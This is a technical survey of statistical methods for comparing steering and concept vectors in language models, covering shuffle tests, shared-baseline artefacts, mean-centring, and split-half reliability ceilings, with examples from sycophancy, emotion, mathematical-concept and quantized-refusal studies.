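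To test whether a contrast is real, a researcher should therefore compare the difference vector's length with the lengths from shuffled labels before normalising. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) describes a general version of this test. After each shuffle, the researcher recomputes the direction that separates the groups, projects the data onto it, and measures the separation. If the direction is the difference between the group means, and the separation is the gap between the projected means, the test statistic is the length of the difference vector.

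Normalisation can hide a signal in other statistics too. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a shuffle test on the features of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many components. The largest difference in average activation between two sets of text was 31.55. In 200 shuffles of the labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. But dividing the differences by their standard deviations made the statistic larger for random labels than for the real ones.

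The number of standard deviations by which a difference vector's length exceeds the mean length under shuffled labels is still a poor measure of how strong a contrast is. Strong contrasts also produce long vectors when the labels are shuffled, which widens the null distribution. In gene-expression data, Yang and colleagues found that the contrast between leukaemia and bladder cancer scored lower on this measure than the contrast between bladder and breast cancer, although leukaemia is plainly the most distinct of the three. Using only balanced shuffles, which move half of each group into the other, corrected the order.

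Most steering experiments rescale every vector to a common strength so that the effects are comparable. This removes differences in length, so a shuffled vector with a cosine of 0.9 to the real one becomes almost a copy of it.

### Exchangeability

The p-value in a shuffle test is the share of labellings, counting the real one, that do at least as well as the real one. Its validity depends on exchangeability under the null hypothesis, which *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) defines as the condition that rearranging the data leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. For swaps within pairs, it is enough that the pairs are independent and that each difference **d**ᵢ is as likely as −**d**ᵢ. The real labelling is then one of 2ⁿ equally likely ones, so it has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%.

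The proof in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) also requires the rearrangements to form a group, so that applying any two in succession gives another member of the group. The set of all sign flips is a group, but the set of balanced shuffles isn't, and Hemerik and Goeman warn that balanced shuffles tend to make p-values too small.

This holds even if the shuffled vectors are related to the real one. Suppose again that all pairs differ by the same vector. Half of the shuffles then point in exactly the real direction and, at equal strength, have the same effect, so the p-value is about 0.5 however well the vector works. The test has no power in this case, though it still produces no excess of false positives.

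The anti-sycophancy vector is a milder case. It raised the score by 4.23 on average, and four of the 320 shuffles raised it more, which gives a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016. Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the vector failed, though it would have passed with two exceedances instead of four. The four shuffles that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Luo and colleagues let the failure stand and argue that the retained alignment does not make the test invalid. It does limit what the test can distinguish: the real vector was competing partly against near-copies of itself, so the failure is weak evidence that the effect has nothing to do with the labels. (The vector also failed a stricter requirement on the items where it worked worst, and there it did no better than isotropic directions.)

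Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used the same kind of shuffle on four models and seven behaviours, with 20 shuffles for each of 109 steering settings. The real vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average and the shuffled ones by 0.001. Shuffles point along the real vector and against it equally often, so their effects would average roughly zero even if many of them worked as well as the real vector. This weakens Raj's argument that the difference in averages is evidence that the effect is specific to the learned direction. Comparing the real vector with the best shuffles is more informative. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled effects in 53% of settings in Llama 3.1, 70% in Mistral, 79% in Qwen2.5 and 96% in Llama 2. Against isotropic directions of the same length, the rates were 91% to 100%. Raj notes that the percentile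 is rough with only 20 draws, but shuffles that retain alignment with the real vector would produce this pattern.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, contrasts the shuffled-label null with the covariance-matched null. The shuffled-label null tests whether the fitting procedure would produce the same effect without the information in the labels. If the real vector passes, something that goes with the labels matters, but this need not be the intended concept. In the construction data of Luo and colleagues, every positive answer begins with "No" and every negative one with "Yes", so a vector for "No" would pass this test as easily as a vector for honesty.

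Luo and colleagues' later results show some sign of this. They tested steering vectors in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. They scored each model's answers in two ways, which gave four combinations of model and scoring method. Steering raised the score in all four when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. They interpret this as general opposition to the user rather than correction of errors.

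A vector can outperform vectors built from its shuffled labels when the contrast is strong enough. A vector that made the model continue English text in French passed against all three nulls in both models. But the experiment used balanced shuffles within blocks of 16 pairs, so Hemerik and Goeman's warning applies. None of the passes held under a sensitivity analysis that allowed small departures from exchangeability.

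### Cosine and effect at equal disturbance

Luo and colleagues measured the cosine and the effect of all 960 null directions, so they could plot one against the other. The effects below are bin averages, as percentages of the real vector's effect.

| Cosine with the real vector | Effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
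| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

A direction with a cosine of only 0.30 thus appears to produce almost three quarters of the effect. Luo and colleagues conclude that beating random directions does not show that a vector is the unique direction for a behaviour, because the curve is nearly flat where a unique direction would have to stand out.

Much of the flatness, however, arises because a disturbance of this size apparently raises the score somewhat whichever way it points. Directions with a cosine of zero should have no effect on average, because each is as likely as its opposite, yet they had 29% of the real vector's effect. Taking half the difference between the effects at opposite cosines removes this part, leaving 0.61 at a cosine of 0.12, 2.15 at 0.49, 3.76 at about 0.89, and 4.07 for the real vector and its exact reverse. The first three are 15%, 53% and 93% of the last,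 or nearly proportional to the cosine. By this estimate, a direction with a cosine of 0.30 has about a third of the effect that depends on direction, not 73%.

The curve describes one behaviour at one layer of one model. It is not evidence that raising the cosine causes a larger effect, because Luo and colleagues observed the cosines rather than setting them, and the three nulls differ in more than their alignment with the real vector. The rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94 within the shuffles, 0.84 within the eight-dimensional null, and only 0.16 among isotropic directions, whose cosines hardly vary.

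As with the text and image vectors, two directions can have similar effects without a high cosine. In another experiment in *SteerCheck*, the real vector had a cosine of only 0.15 with the gradient of the score, the direction to which the score is most sensitive. Luo and colleagues built artificial directions with a cosine of 0.20 with the gradient. At the same disturbance, these raised the score by 4.27, slightly more than the real vector did. If the part of such a direction at right angles to the gradient is random, the direction's cosine with the real vector is only about 0.03.

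Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot identify a steering direction. For five traits in two models, they compared the difference vector with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and the cosine of −0.54 could equally have been +0.54. If a vector and its near-opposite seem to work equally well, the likelier explanation is that neither changed the trait much.

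Raj also steered with the vector for one behaviour and measured the effect on another. Over 1,176 such measurements in four models, the cosine between the two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect. The rank correlation between their absolute values was only 0.04. Across behaviours, the cosine therefore weakly predicts the direction of the effect and barely predicts its size.

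## Mathematical concept vectors and the component that all of them share

Vectors for different concepts can have a high cosine because the method that produced them gave them all the same component. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found this with vectors for mathematical concepts such as group, graph and metric space. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average cosine between two of them was 0.73, more than 40 standard deviations above zero under a null of uniformly random directions. Subtracting the mean vector over all the concepts reduced the average to 0.00.

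### Nearly parallel vectors for different concepts

The study covers 201 concepts: 101 are structures (such as groups), 35 are proof techniques (such as induction), and the rest are constructions, properties, theorems and particular objects. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. It was told not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. Gangloff ran the texts through R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B, two Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model, and recorded the activation at the last token of each text. A concept's vector is the mean activation over its texts minus a baseline.

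Steering studies most often use a single baseline corpus. Gangloff tried two, one of general mathematics and one of texts on history, biology, cooking, law and music. Three other constructions are meant to remove what the vectors share. The results below are for 136 of the concepts at layer 16.

| Construction | Mean cosine, 7B | Mean cosine, 32B | Separation, 7B | Separation, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
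| Minus non-mathematical texts | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Minus general mathematics | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Same, mathematics direction projected out | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Same, top ten principal components removed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Minus the mean over all concepts | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Separation is the probability that a text about a concept lies further along that concept's vector than a text about another concept, so chance level is 0.5. In two more models, the mean cosines were 0.68 and 0.79 with general mathematics as the baseline, and 0.00 in both with the mean over all concepts as the baseline.

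The mean cosine also gives the size of the shared component. If we scale many vectors to length 1 and average them, the squared length of the average is close to their mean cosine. A mean cosine of 0.73 therefore means that at least 73% of the scaled vectors' total squared length lies along a single direction.

Part of the component that the vectors share comes from mathematics in general. The difference vector between general mathematics and the non-mathematical texts is 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as the median concept vector measured against a general-mathematics baseline. But switching to that baseline lowered the mean cosine only from 0.80 to 0.73, so the vectors must share something else too.

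The component that the vectors share seems to be a style of writing. When Gangloff steered R1-Qwen-7B with these vectors at high strength, 94% of the output words were connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Let". Steering with random directions or the mathematics direction did not have this effect. The concept texts were textbook passages, competition solutions and tutorials, which presumably contain more step-by-step derivation than the general corpus.

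The shared component makes the vectors nearly useless for telling concepts apart. In R1-Qwen-7B, texts about one concept scored 86% as high on an unrelated concept's vector as texts about the unrelated concept did. They scored 96% as high on the vector of their parent concept (the next broader one) as the parent's own texts did. With the mean over all concepts as the baseline, these figures were −3% and 76%.

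### Real differences and shared sampling error

A shared component is real if the baseline differs from all the concepts in format, length or register, or because it has no instruction. For example, two instructions that tell a medical classifier how serious its errors are both differ from a baseline with no instruction, whatever severity they state.

The component can also be an artefact of subtracting the same baseline sample twice, as in the earlier example with 150 neutral prompts. To derive its size in general, suppose that A, B and C are random samples from one population of prompts, with n prompts each in A and B and m in C. Let **a**, **b** and **c** be the errors of the three sample means. The inner product of A − C and B − C is

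(**a** − **c**)·(**b** − **c**) = **a**·**b** − **a**·**c** − **c**·**b** + ‖**c**‖²

The first three terms average zero because the errors are independent. The last averages tr Σ/m, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Each difference vector has an average squared length of tr Σ(1/n + 1/m), so

expected cosine ≈ (1/m)/(1/n + 1/m) = n/(n + m)

With three samples of equal size, this is 0.5. It falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, when the baseline sample is ten times larger. *Steering Awareness* uses one prompt against 152 neutral words, which gives 0.007.

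In a space with many effective dimensions, the means of three independent samples of equal size are all about the same distance apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle. The difference vectors from one mean to the other two are therefore about 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of about 0.5. Larger samples shrink the triangle but keep its shape, so the cosine is still about 0.5 with 10,000 prompts per sample.

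Other fields have the same problem. In *When normalization induces correlation*, Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026) derive the equivalent formula for ordinary correlations and test it on gene-expression data. When they subtracted one randomly chosen gene from all the others, the average correlation between random pairs of genes rose from 0.02 to 0.59. Three standard ways of normalising the data raised it to between 0.58 and 0.72. In clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group, a subgroup may seem to benefit from every treatment. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* argues that such a result more likely comes from chance variation in the control group.

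If the population differences are **d**₁ and **d**₂, the expected inner product is **d**₁·**d**₂ + tr Σ/m, so the artefact matters only when the shared error is not small compared with the real effects. For example, two real differences might be at right angles, each of length 7.4, in 4,096 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. The shared baseline then raises their expected cosine from 0 to 0.30 with 100 prompts in every sample, or to 0.07 with 1,000.

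For the mathematical concepts, the artefact is probably a small part of the shared component. When the vectors are measured from the mean over all concepts, their split-half cosine is about 0.70 in the middle layers, which limits how large the sampling error can be. If the baseline corpus was about as large and as varied as a concept's own corpus, its sampling error made up roughly a tenth of the shared component, or less.

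Researchers can avoid this problem by giving each vector its own baseline sample, for instance by splitting the baseline prompts at random into two halves. The errors are then independent, and the expected cosine between two vectors with no real effect is zero. However, with three samples of equal size, splitting the baseline makes the squared error of each vector 1.5 times as large. If that is too much noise, a researcher can instead keep the full baseline, estimate tr Σ/m from the scatter of the baseline activations, and subtract it from the inner product.

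The samples must be independent at the level at which the errors arise. In Kuli's speech study, recordings by one speaker share errors, so a random split of the recordings would leave the two baselines related. (For a similar reason, Gangloff uses a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole mathematical structures instead of pairs of them.) Kuli's comparison between different speakers avoids these shared errors, but the two vectors also no longer share neutral recordings, so some of the drop in similarity that Kuli attributes to shared voices may come from the separate baselines.

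Separate samples remove only the shared error. If all the baseline texts are written in a different style from the concept texts, that difference will be present in both halves of the baseline, and the real shared component will remain.

### Mean-centring and what it forces

Mean-centring, which subtracts the mean over all concepts from each vector, removes both kinds of shared component. Any baseline the vectors share cancels, along with its error, leaving each concept's mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means.

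The name comes from *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023), which addressed a different problem with vectors that were plain mean activations over a set of texts. In GPT-2 XL, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all promoted the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After the mean over general training text was subtracted, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports vector "victorious". In GPT-J-6B, centring also raised the accuracy of vectors meant to trigger simple tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at the best layer, though it did not help at every layer. This method removes the constant offset of activations, which any difference of means already removes. Centring over concepts also removes whatever the concepts' texts have in common.

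This has a side effect. The centred vectors **v**₁ to **v**_K sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. If each has length L and the average cosine between different vectors is c,

0 = ‖Σ **v**ᵢ‖² = KL² + K(K − 1)L²c

which gives c = −1/(K − 1). If the original vectors were unrelated, meaning at right angles and equally long, every pair has exactly this cosine after centring. It is −1 for two vectors, −0.5 for three, −0.2 for six and −0.005 for 201. The last value is negligible, but with three concepts a researcher could easily mistake the effect for opposition between them.

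Emotion studies differ widely in how many emotions they centre over. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) centres over 171, which forces the average cosine between pairs to −0.006. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) centres over six. If those six vectors are about equally long, the average is about −0.2, so two emotions with a cosine of 0 are more alike than the average pair.

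Leaving a concept out of its own baseline does not change the cosines between concepts. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) subtracts from each of eight emotion vectors the mean of the other seven. The result is the centred vector multiplied by 8/7, so the directions are the same and the average cosine forced by centring is still −1/7, or about −0.14.

Centring can also make a concept with no signal of its own look reliable. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated brain responses to faces and houses in two sets of scans. Between the two sets, face responses correlated at 0.7 and house responses at 0.3. Faces also correlated with houses at 0.3, so houses had no signal of their own. After centring within each set, the house pattern was the face pattern with its sign reversed.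 Faces and houses then each had a correlation of about 0.29 between sets, and the correlation of faces with houses was −0.29.

Centring a set of concept vectors (subtracting their mean) adds a spurious component to any vector that lacks what the others share. Suppose nine of ten vectors contain a component **s** and the tenth does not. The mean contains 0.9**s**, so centring leaves 0.1**s** in the nine and puts −0.9**s** into the tenth. The tenth vector would then have a high split-half cosine and point away from the others, although its concept has no effect along **s**.

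Garrido and colleagues recommend using the original data in most cases, but make an exception when all the conditions are very highly correlated. The mathematical concepts fit that exception, and because there are more than a hundred of them, the forced correlation is tiny.

Another drawback of centring is a lower reliability ceiling. The shared component is large and stable, so when it is removed, noise makes up a bigger share of what remains. For the mathematical concepts, a split-half cosine of 0.70 after centring would correspond to roughly 0.9 before it. Gangloff notes that the 0.70 limits the cosine any single concept can show. A researcher therefore has to recompute the ceiling after centring, because two identical directions would look different when compared against the old one.

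### Projecting out and matching

With only a few vectors, a researcher can instead estimate the shared direction and subtract each vector's component along it. Kuli did this for four emotions, using the direction that captures the most of the vectors' squared length.

Projecting out the shared direction also forces negative cosines. The remainders sum to zero when each is weighted by its vector's original cosine with the shared direction. Those cosines were 0.89 to 0.94 for anger, happiness and surprise, but only 0.245 in absolute value for sadness. Given these numbers alone, the average cosine among the first three must be about −0.4 after the projection. Kuli measured −0.56 between anger and happiness, which is not far from this.

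Projecting the top ten principal components out of the mathematical vectors raised their mean cosine in R1-Qwen-7B from 0.73 to 0.78. This is probably because principal components describe how texts differ from one another, so removing them takes away some of what distinguishes the concepts but leaves the constant difference from the baseline.

Several emotion studies estimate the unwanted directions from neutral text and remove enough principal components to cover half of its variance. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* warns that this may discard information about sentiment. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* had to reconstruct the neutral texts because the original study had not published them, so it also keeps the uncleaned vectors and reports where the results depend on which vectors are used. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for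 Activation Steering* (2026) centres the classes and then removes from a target's vector only the directions in which the other classes vary more than the target does.

Researchers can prevent much of the problem by comparing an instruction with unrelated instructions of the same length, format and tone, instead of with no instruction. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) does something similar for single words. Every prompt contains the phrase "tell me something about" followed by a noun, and each steering vector is the activation at one noun minus the mean over a list of 32, so the effect of the surrounding sentence cancels.

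The comparison texts have to match the concept texts in everything the concept texts share. General mathematics texts matched them in subject but apparently not in style, and the mean cosine stayed at 0.73.

Matched prompts also have their own content, which is subtracted from every vector. If the unrelated instruction asks for short answers, two vectors that use it as a baseline will both point away from short answers. Using many unrelated instructions averages out this effect, and giving each vector its own set keeps the remaining errors independent across vectors.

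### Ranking against unrelated concepts

One can also leave the shared component in and compare the cosine with those for unrelated concepts. Gangloff uses this approach to test whether a concept's vector is related to its writing vector, the direction that most raises the model's score for the first token of the concept's name. In R1-Qwen-7B, the median cosine between the two was 0.02. The standard deviation for random directions is 0.017, so a typical concept's cosine is barely distinguishable from chance.

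Gangloff therefore drew random sets of 12 concepts and counted how often a concept's vector had a higher cosine with its own writing vector than with any of the other 11. Guessing would give 8%. Among concepts with single-token names, the rate was 36% for mathematics and 75% for emotions in R1-Qwen-7B, and 28% and 78% in R1-Qwen-32B. So the mathematical vectors seem to be linked specifically to their names, which the raw cosines were too small to show. However, only 15 mathematical concepts have single-token names.

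The ranking works because anything that all 12 writing vectors share adds about the same amount to all 12 cosines, so their order doesn't change. A writing vector that is close to every concept vector ranks first for all 12 concepts but is the correct match for only one. Emotions might still be easy to identify only because they differ along a few broad axes, such as pleasant versus unpleasant. To check this, Gangloff removed the top two principal components, and the rate at layer 50 of R1-Qwen-32B stayed at 86%.

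A high rank doesn't mean a strong effect. With a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02, a concept vector needs 50 to 100 times the strength of the writing vector to promote the name equally, and the text becomes incoherent long before that. The cosine does predict how high the name ranks among the tokens that steering promotes. Across 48 mathematical concepts, the rank correlation between the cosine and the name's position (1 is the most promoted) was −0.75 in the smaller model and −0.85 in the larger one. The cosines between steering vectors in earlier cases were poorer predictors, probably because neither vector was the direction to which the outcome is most sensitive. Here, the writing vector is approximately that direction.

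The same comparison works for any two difference vectors if the recipe can also produce vectors for other concepts. With 19 unrelated concepts, the pair of interest has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first if it is no more related than the rest.

The result depends on how far apart the unrelated concepts are in the network of definitions. Gangloff compared pairs such as abelian group and group, where the second concept includes the first, with pairs of unrelated structures. With centred vectors in R1-Qwen-7B, the related pair scored higher 90% of the time, but the unrelated structures were also further apart in the network. When Gangloff compared broader concepts at least three steps away with unrelated ones at the same distance, the figure was 49% to 55% across models and layers, which is about chance. The vectors reflect how close two concepts are, but not which one includes the other.

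### When the shared component is the finding

Removing the shared component makes sense for studying what distinguishes one concept from another, but it may remove evidence that several concepts use a common mechanism.

Kuli's steering results show that the shared component can matter for behaviour. When the unmodified anger vector was used for steering, an emotion classifier gave the resulting speech a 0.184 probability of anger and 0.334 of happiness. Removing half of the shared component and rescaling the vector to its original length raised anger to 0.288 and lowered happiness to 0.162. Removing all of it lowered anger to 0.016. The shared component therefore contributes much of what makes the speech sound angry, but it also makes the speech sound happy. Removing even half of it from the surprise vector lowered the probability of surprise from 0.139 to 0.044. The sadness vector, which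 barely overlaps with the shared component, kept its effect throughout.

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether steering that makes a model admit to following one kind of cue also works for other kinds. They built difference vectors for several kinds of cue, and at a common middle layer the average cosine between them was 0.88 in two Gemma models and 0.71 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Subtracting the mean vector across cues would hide this agreement, because with four cues and centred vectors of equal length, the average cosine is −0.33 however similar the original vectors were.

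But the cue vectors may agree for reasons other than a general tendency to acknowledge cues. Responses that mention a cue may also be longer or more hesitant than responses that ignore it, and this difference would appear in every vector. This explanation is more plausible in Qwen, where steering hardly changed how often the model acknowledged the Stanford professor's supposed opinion. Building vectors from the same questions for unrelated contrasts, such as long versus short or hesitant versus confident responses, would help test it. If the cue vectors are about as close to these as they are to each other, their agreement is not specific to acknowledging cues.

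## The refusal direction in quantized models and the limit set by sampling noise

Two estimates of the same direction from different prompts do not agree perfectly, so sampling noise sets the upper reference point for a cosine. Varshney measures this agreement in a study of quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits (such as 8 or 4 instead of 16) and rounds them slightly as a result. Researchers usually compute steering vectors in the full-precision model, but many users run a quantized one, so it matters whether the rounding changes the directions.

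Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that quantization hardly changes the refusal direction, which is the mean activation for harmful instructions minus the mean for harmless ones. They computed this direction in two Llama models and in compressed versions of them. The cosine between the original and quantized directions was 0.996 in Llama-2-7B for both quantization methods they tried, and 0.990 and 0.994 in Llama-3-8B. Pruning, which sets unimportant weights to zero, gave cosines between 0.34 and 0.90. They conclude that quantized models keep the original refusal mechanism, and that this is why they stay safer than pruned ones.

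Part of that contrast may come from the procedure. Chhabra and Khalili picked the most effective layer and token position separately for each model. In four of the five pruned models the choice changed, so those cosines compare vectors from different layers or token positions. The pruned model whose choice did not change had the highest cosine of the five, 0.902.

Varshney's objection concerns the 0.996. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what cosine two independent estimates of one refusal direction would have.

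### The split-half cosine

Suppose a researcher randomly splits n harmful and n harmless prompts into two halves, computes a difference vector from each half, and takes the cosine between the two vectors (the split-half cosine). Let δ be the length of the true difference vector, and let the activations scatter around their class mean with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates.

A half contains n/2 prompts per class, so each class mean has an error variance of 2σ²/n per coordinate, and the difference between two class means has 4σ²/n. Over d coordinates, the squared length of the error averages 4dσ²/n. The errors of the two halves are independent, so the expected inner product of the two vectors is δ², while each has an expected squared length of δ² + 4dσ²/n. Therefore

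expected split-half cosine ≈ δ²/(δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1/(1 + 4/κ)

where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ. The separation ρ is the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. The sample size, the separation and the dimension affect the expected cosine only through κ. (Varshney calls the result a "noise floor", although it is the highest value that two such estimates can be expected to reach.)

Varshney checked the formula by simulation in eleven settings, with 300 runs each, and it was never off by more than 0.0015. Six of the settings were:

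| Prompts per class (n) | Dimensions (d) | Separation (ρ) | κ | Predicted cosine | Simulated cosine (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 64 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.161 | 0.159 (0.122) |
| 128 | 2,304 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.182 | 0.182 (0.020) |
| 512 | 4,096 | 3 | 1.12 | 0.220 | 0.220 (0.014) |
| 512 | 4,096 | 10 | 12.5 | 0.758 | 0.758 (0.005) |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.758 | 0.758 (0.005) |
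| 89 | 1,536 | 61.33 | 217.9 | 0.982 | 0.982 (0.0006) |

In the third row, 512 prompts per class give a split-half cosine of only 0.22. The cosine is low because the separation of three standard deviations is spread over 4,096 coordinates, which leaves less than 0.05 standard deviations in each.

Real refusal directions are much better separated. Varshney measured ρ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (d = 1,536), using 256 prompts per class from two public collections.

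| Layer | ρ | κ | Predicted split-half cosine | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.3 | 196 | 0.9800 | 0.9808 |
| 8 | 33.5 | 188 | 0.9791 | 0.9799 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 180 | 0.9783 | 0.9790 |
| 16 | 61.3 | 627 | 0.9937 | 0.9939 |
| 20 | 59.0 | 581 | 0.9932 | 0.9935 |
| 24 | 56.1 | 525 | 0.9924 | 0.9928 |

The formula fits well even though activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The expected squared length of the error depends on the covariance matrix only through its trace, which is the total variance, so the formula keeps the same form for any covariance when the trace replaces dσ².

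Noise lengthens the estimated vector, which inflates the estimate of ρ. In a simulation with d = 2,048 and 256 prompts per class, the uncorrected estimate was 5.00 when the true value was 3, and 4.03 when it was 0.5. Varshney subtracts the expected contribution of the noise, 2dσ²/n, from the squared length before taking the square root, which brought the estimates to 2.99 and 0.44. At layer 16 of the real model, the correction lowered ρ only slightly, from 61.43 to 61.33.

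κ depends on the prompts as well as the model, so a researcher can't safely reuse a value of κ from another dataset. An early version of the harmless set included instructions such as "Summarize the given passage." with no passage attached. Repairing the set lowered ρ at layer 4 from 40.9 to 34.3, which reduces κ by 30%, but raised ρ at layer 24 from 52.5 to 56.1.

### From half the prompts to all of them

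Researchers normally use the vector from all the data, not half of it. This full-sample vector is the average of the two half-sample vectors, so the squared length of its error is half as large on average. If r is the split-half cosine and E² is the expected squared error of one half,

r = δ²/(δ² + E²)

and the reliability of the full-sample vector is

R = δ²/(δ² + E²/2) = 2r/(1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a mental test becomes when it is longer. Substituting r = 1/(1 + 4/κ) gives R = 1/(1 + 2/κ). *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* derives the general version, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r) for k times as much data.

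The adjustment is large when r is low. A split-half cosine of 0.22 becomes a reliability R of 0.36, and 0.70 becomes 0.82, but 0.9937 becomes 0.9968. Dividing the noise-corrected squared length of the vector by the uncorrected squared length also gives R, without splitting the data. At layer 16, (61.33/61.43)² is 0.9967, which agrees with the formula up to rounding.

Spearman–Brown works for cosines because averaging two halves cuts the squared length of the error in half, whatever directions the error lies in. It does not work for every similarity measure. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, Kutlu (2026) studied CKA, which compares two models' activations over a set of inputs and depends on the full covariance matrices. Kutlu proves that Spearman–Brown understates the benefit of averaging for CKA unless the noise covariance is proportional to the signal covariance. For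 video clips with up to 18 captions each, Spearman–Brown predictions from two captions were about 0.01 too low, while a formula that accounted for the shape of the noise was within 0.004.

The halves also have to be independent. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that noise correlated between repeated brain recordings raises every estimate of the ceiling, because the estimators count the shared noise as signal. Prompts built from a few templates would also raise the estimated ceiling if every template appeared in both halves.

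### The reliability ceiling and the corrected cosine

For two different difference vectors with independent errors, the raw cosine is approximately the true cosine times Ji's shrinkage factor for each vector, 1/√(1 + E‖**e**‖²/‖**d**‖²). This factor equals √R for that vector, so

raw cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R₁R₂)

The true cosine is at most 1, so √(R₁R₂) is the reliability ceiling. Dividing the raw cosine by this ceiling gives the corrected cosine, which estimates the true cosine. Spearman introduced the same correction for correlations in 1904, calling it the correction for attenuation.

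For example, two vectors with reliabilities of 0.36 and 0.90 have a ceiling of √(0.36 × 0.90) = 0.57, so a raw cosine of 0.40 between them corresponds to a corrected cosine of 0.70. If both reliabilities were 0.90, the corrected cosine would be 0.44.

A ceiling can also show that a low similarity is real. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put meaningless text in front of benchmark questions and measured how much each model's accuracy changed on each question. The text affected different questions in different models, so the changes were uncorrelated between models, with an average correlation of 0.00 on one benchmark. The noise from using only 20 answers per condition was too small to explain this. The changes had a reliability of at least 0.75 in all eight models, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more.

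The reliabilities must apply to the same sample sizes as the vectors being compared, so a cosine between two full-sample vectors needs full-sample reliabilities. Li and Ni state this rule for correlations. Kuli compared emotion vectors built from five speakers each, so the cosines between halves were already the right reference and needed no Spearman–Brown correction.

### When the limit is R and when it is √R

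If both vectors have the same reliability R, the ceiling √(R₁R₂) is R. If one vector has no sampling error, such as a direction taken from the model's weights, its reliability is 1 and the ceiling is √R. For a split-half cosine of 0.70, R is 0.82, so the ceiling is 0.82 against an equally noisy vector and 0.91 against an exact one.

When neuroscientists test how well a model predicts brain recordings, the recordings are noisy but the model's predictions are not, so the highest possible correlation is √R. According to *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, most published work mistakenly uses R as the limit. R is the largest share of variance that a perfect model could explain, which is the square of the highest possible correlation. Because R is smaller than √R, the mistake makes models look closer to perfect than they are. With R = 0.64, a correlation of 0.60 is 75% of the true limit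 of 0.80, but 94% of the mistaken limit of 0.64.

Researchers comparing two steering vectors can make the opposite mistake. If they use √R as the ceiling for two noisy vectors, they set it too high, and two estimates of the same direction will seem to differ.

### Inner products across halves

The corrected cosine can also come straight from inner products, without Spearman–Brown. Let **a**₁ and **a**₂ be the difference vectors from the two halves of one dataset, and **b**₁ and **b**₂ those from the two halves of the other. Independent errors cancel on average in a product across halves, so **a**₁·**a**₂ estimates the squared length of the first true vector, **b**₁·**b**₂ estimates that of the second, and **a**₁·**b**₂ estimates their inner product. This gives

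corrected cosine = ½(**a**₁·**b**₂ + **a**₂·**b**₁)/√((**a**₁·**a**₂)(**b**₁·**b**₂))

Each inner product is unbiased, but their ratio is not exactly unbiased. Zhang and colleagues use such a product to estimate the square of a noisy change, and Kutlu builds the corrected CKA from similar terms. A single random split gives a noisy estimate, so researchers average the products over many splits.

When the same prompts produced both vectors, **a**₁ and **b**₁ contain related errors, but **a**₁ and **b**₂ do not. The numerator contains only products between different halves, so the formula still works in this case, where the simple correction fails.

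### Why corrected cosines exceed 1

A corrected cosine can exceed 1, even though a true cosine cannot, because it is one estimate divided by another. If the true cosine is 1, sampling noise puts the corrected value above 1 about half the time, so a value of 1.02 does not by itself indicate a problem. If the value is too far above 1 for noise to explain, shared errors are the likely reason.

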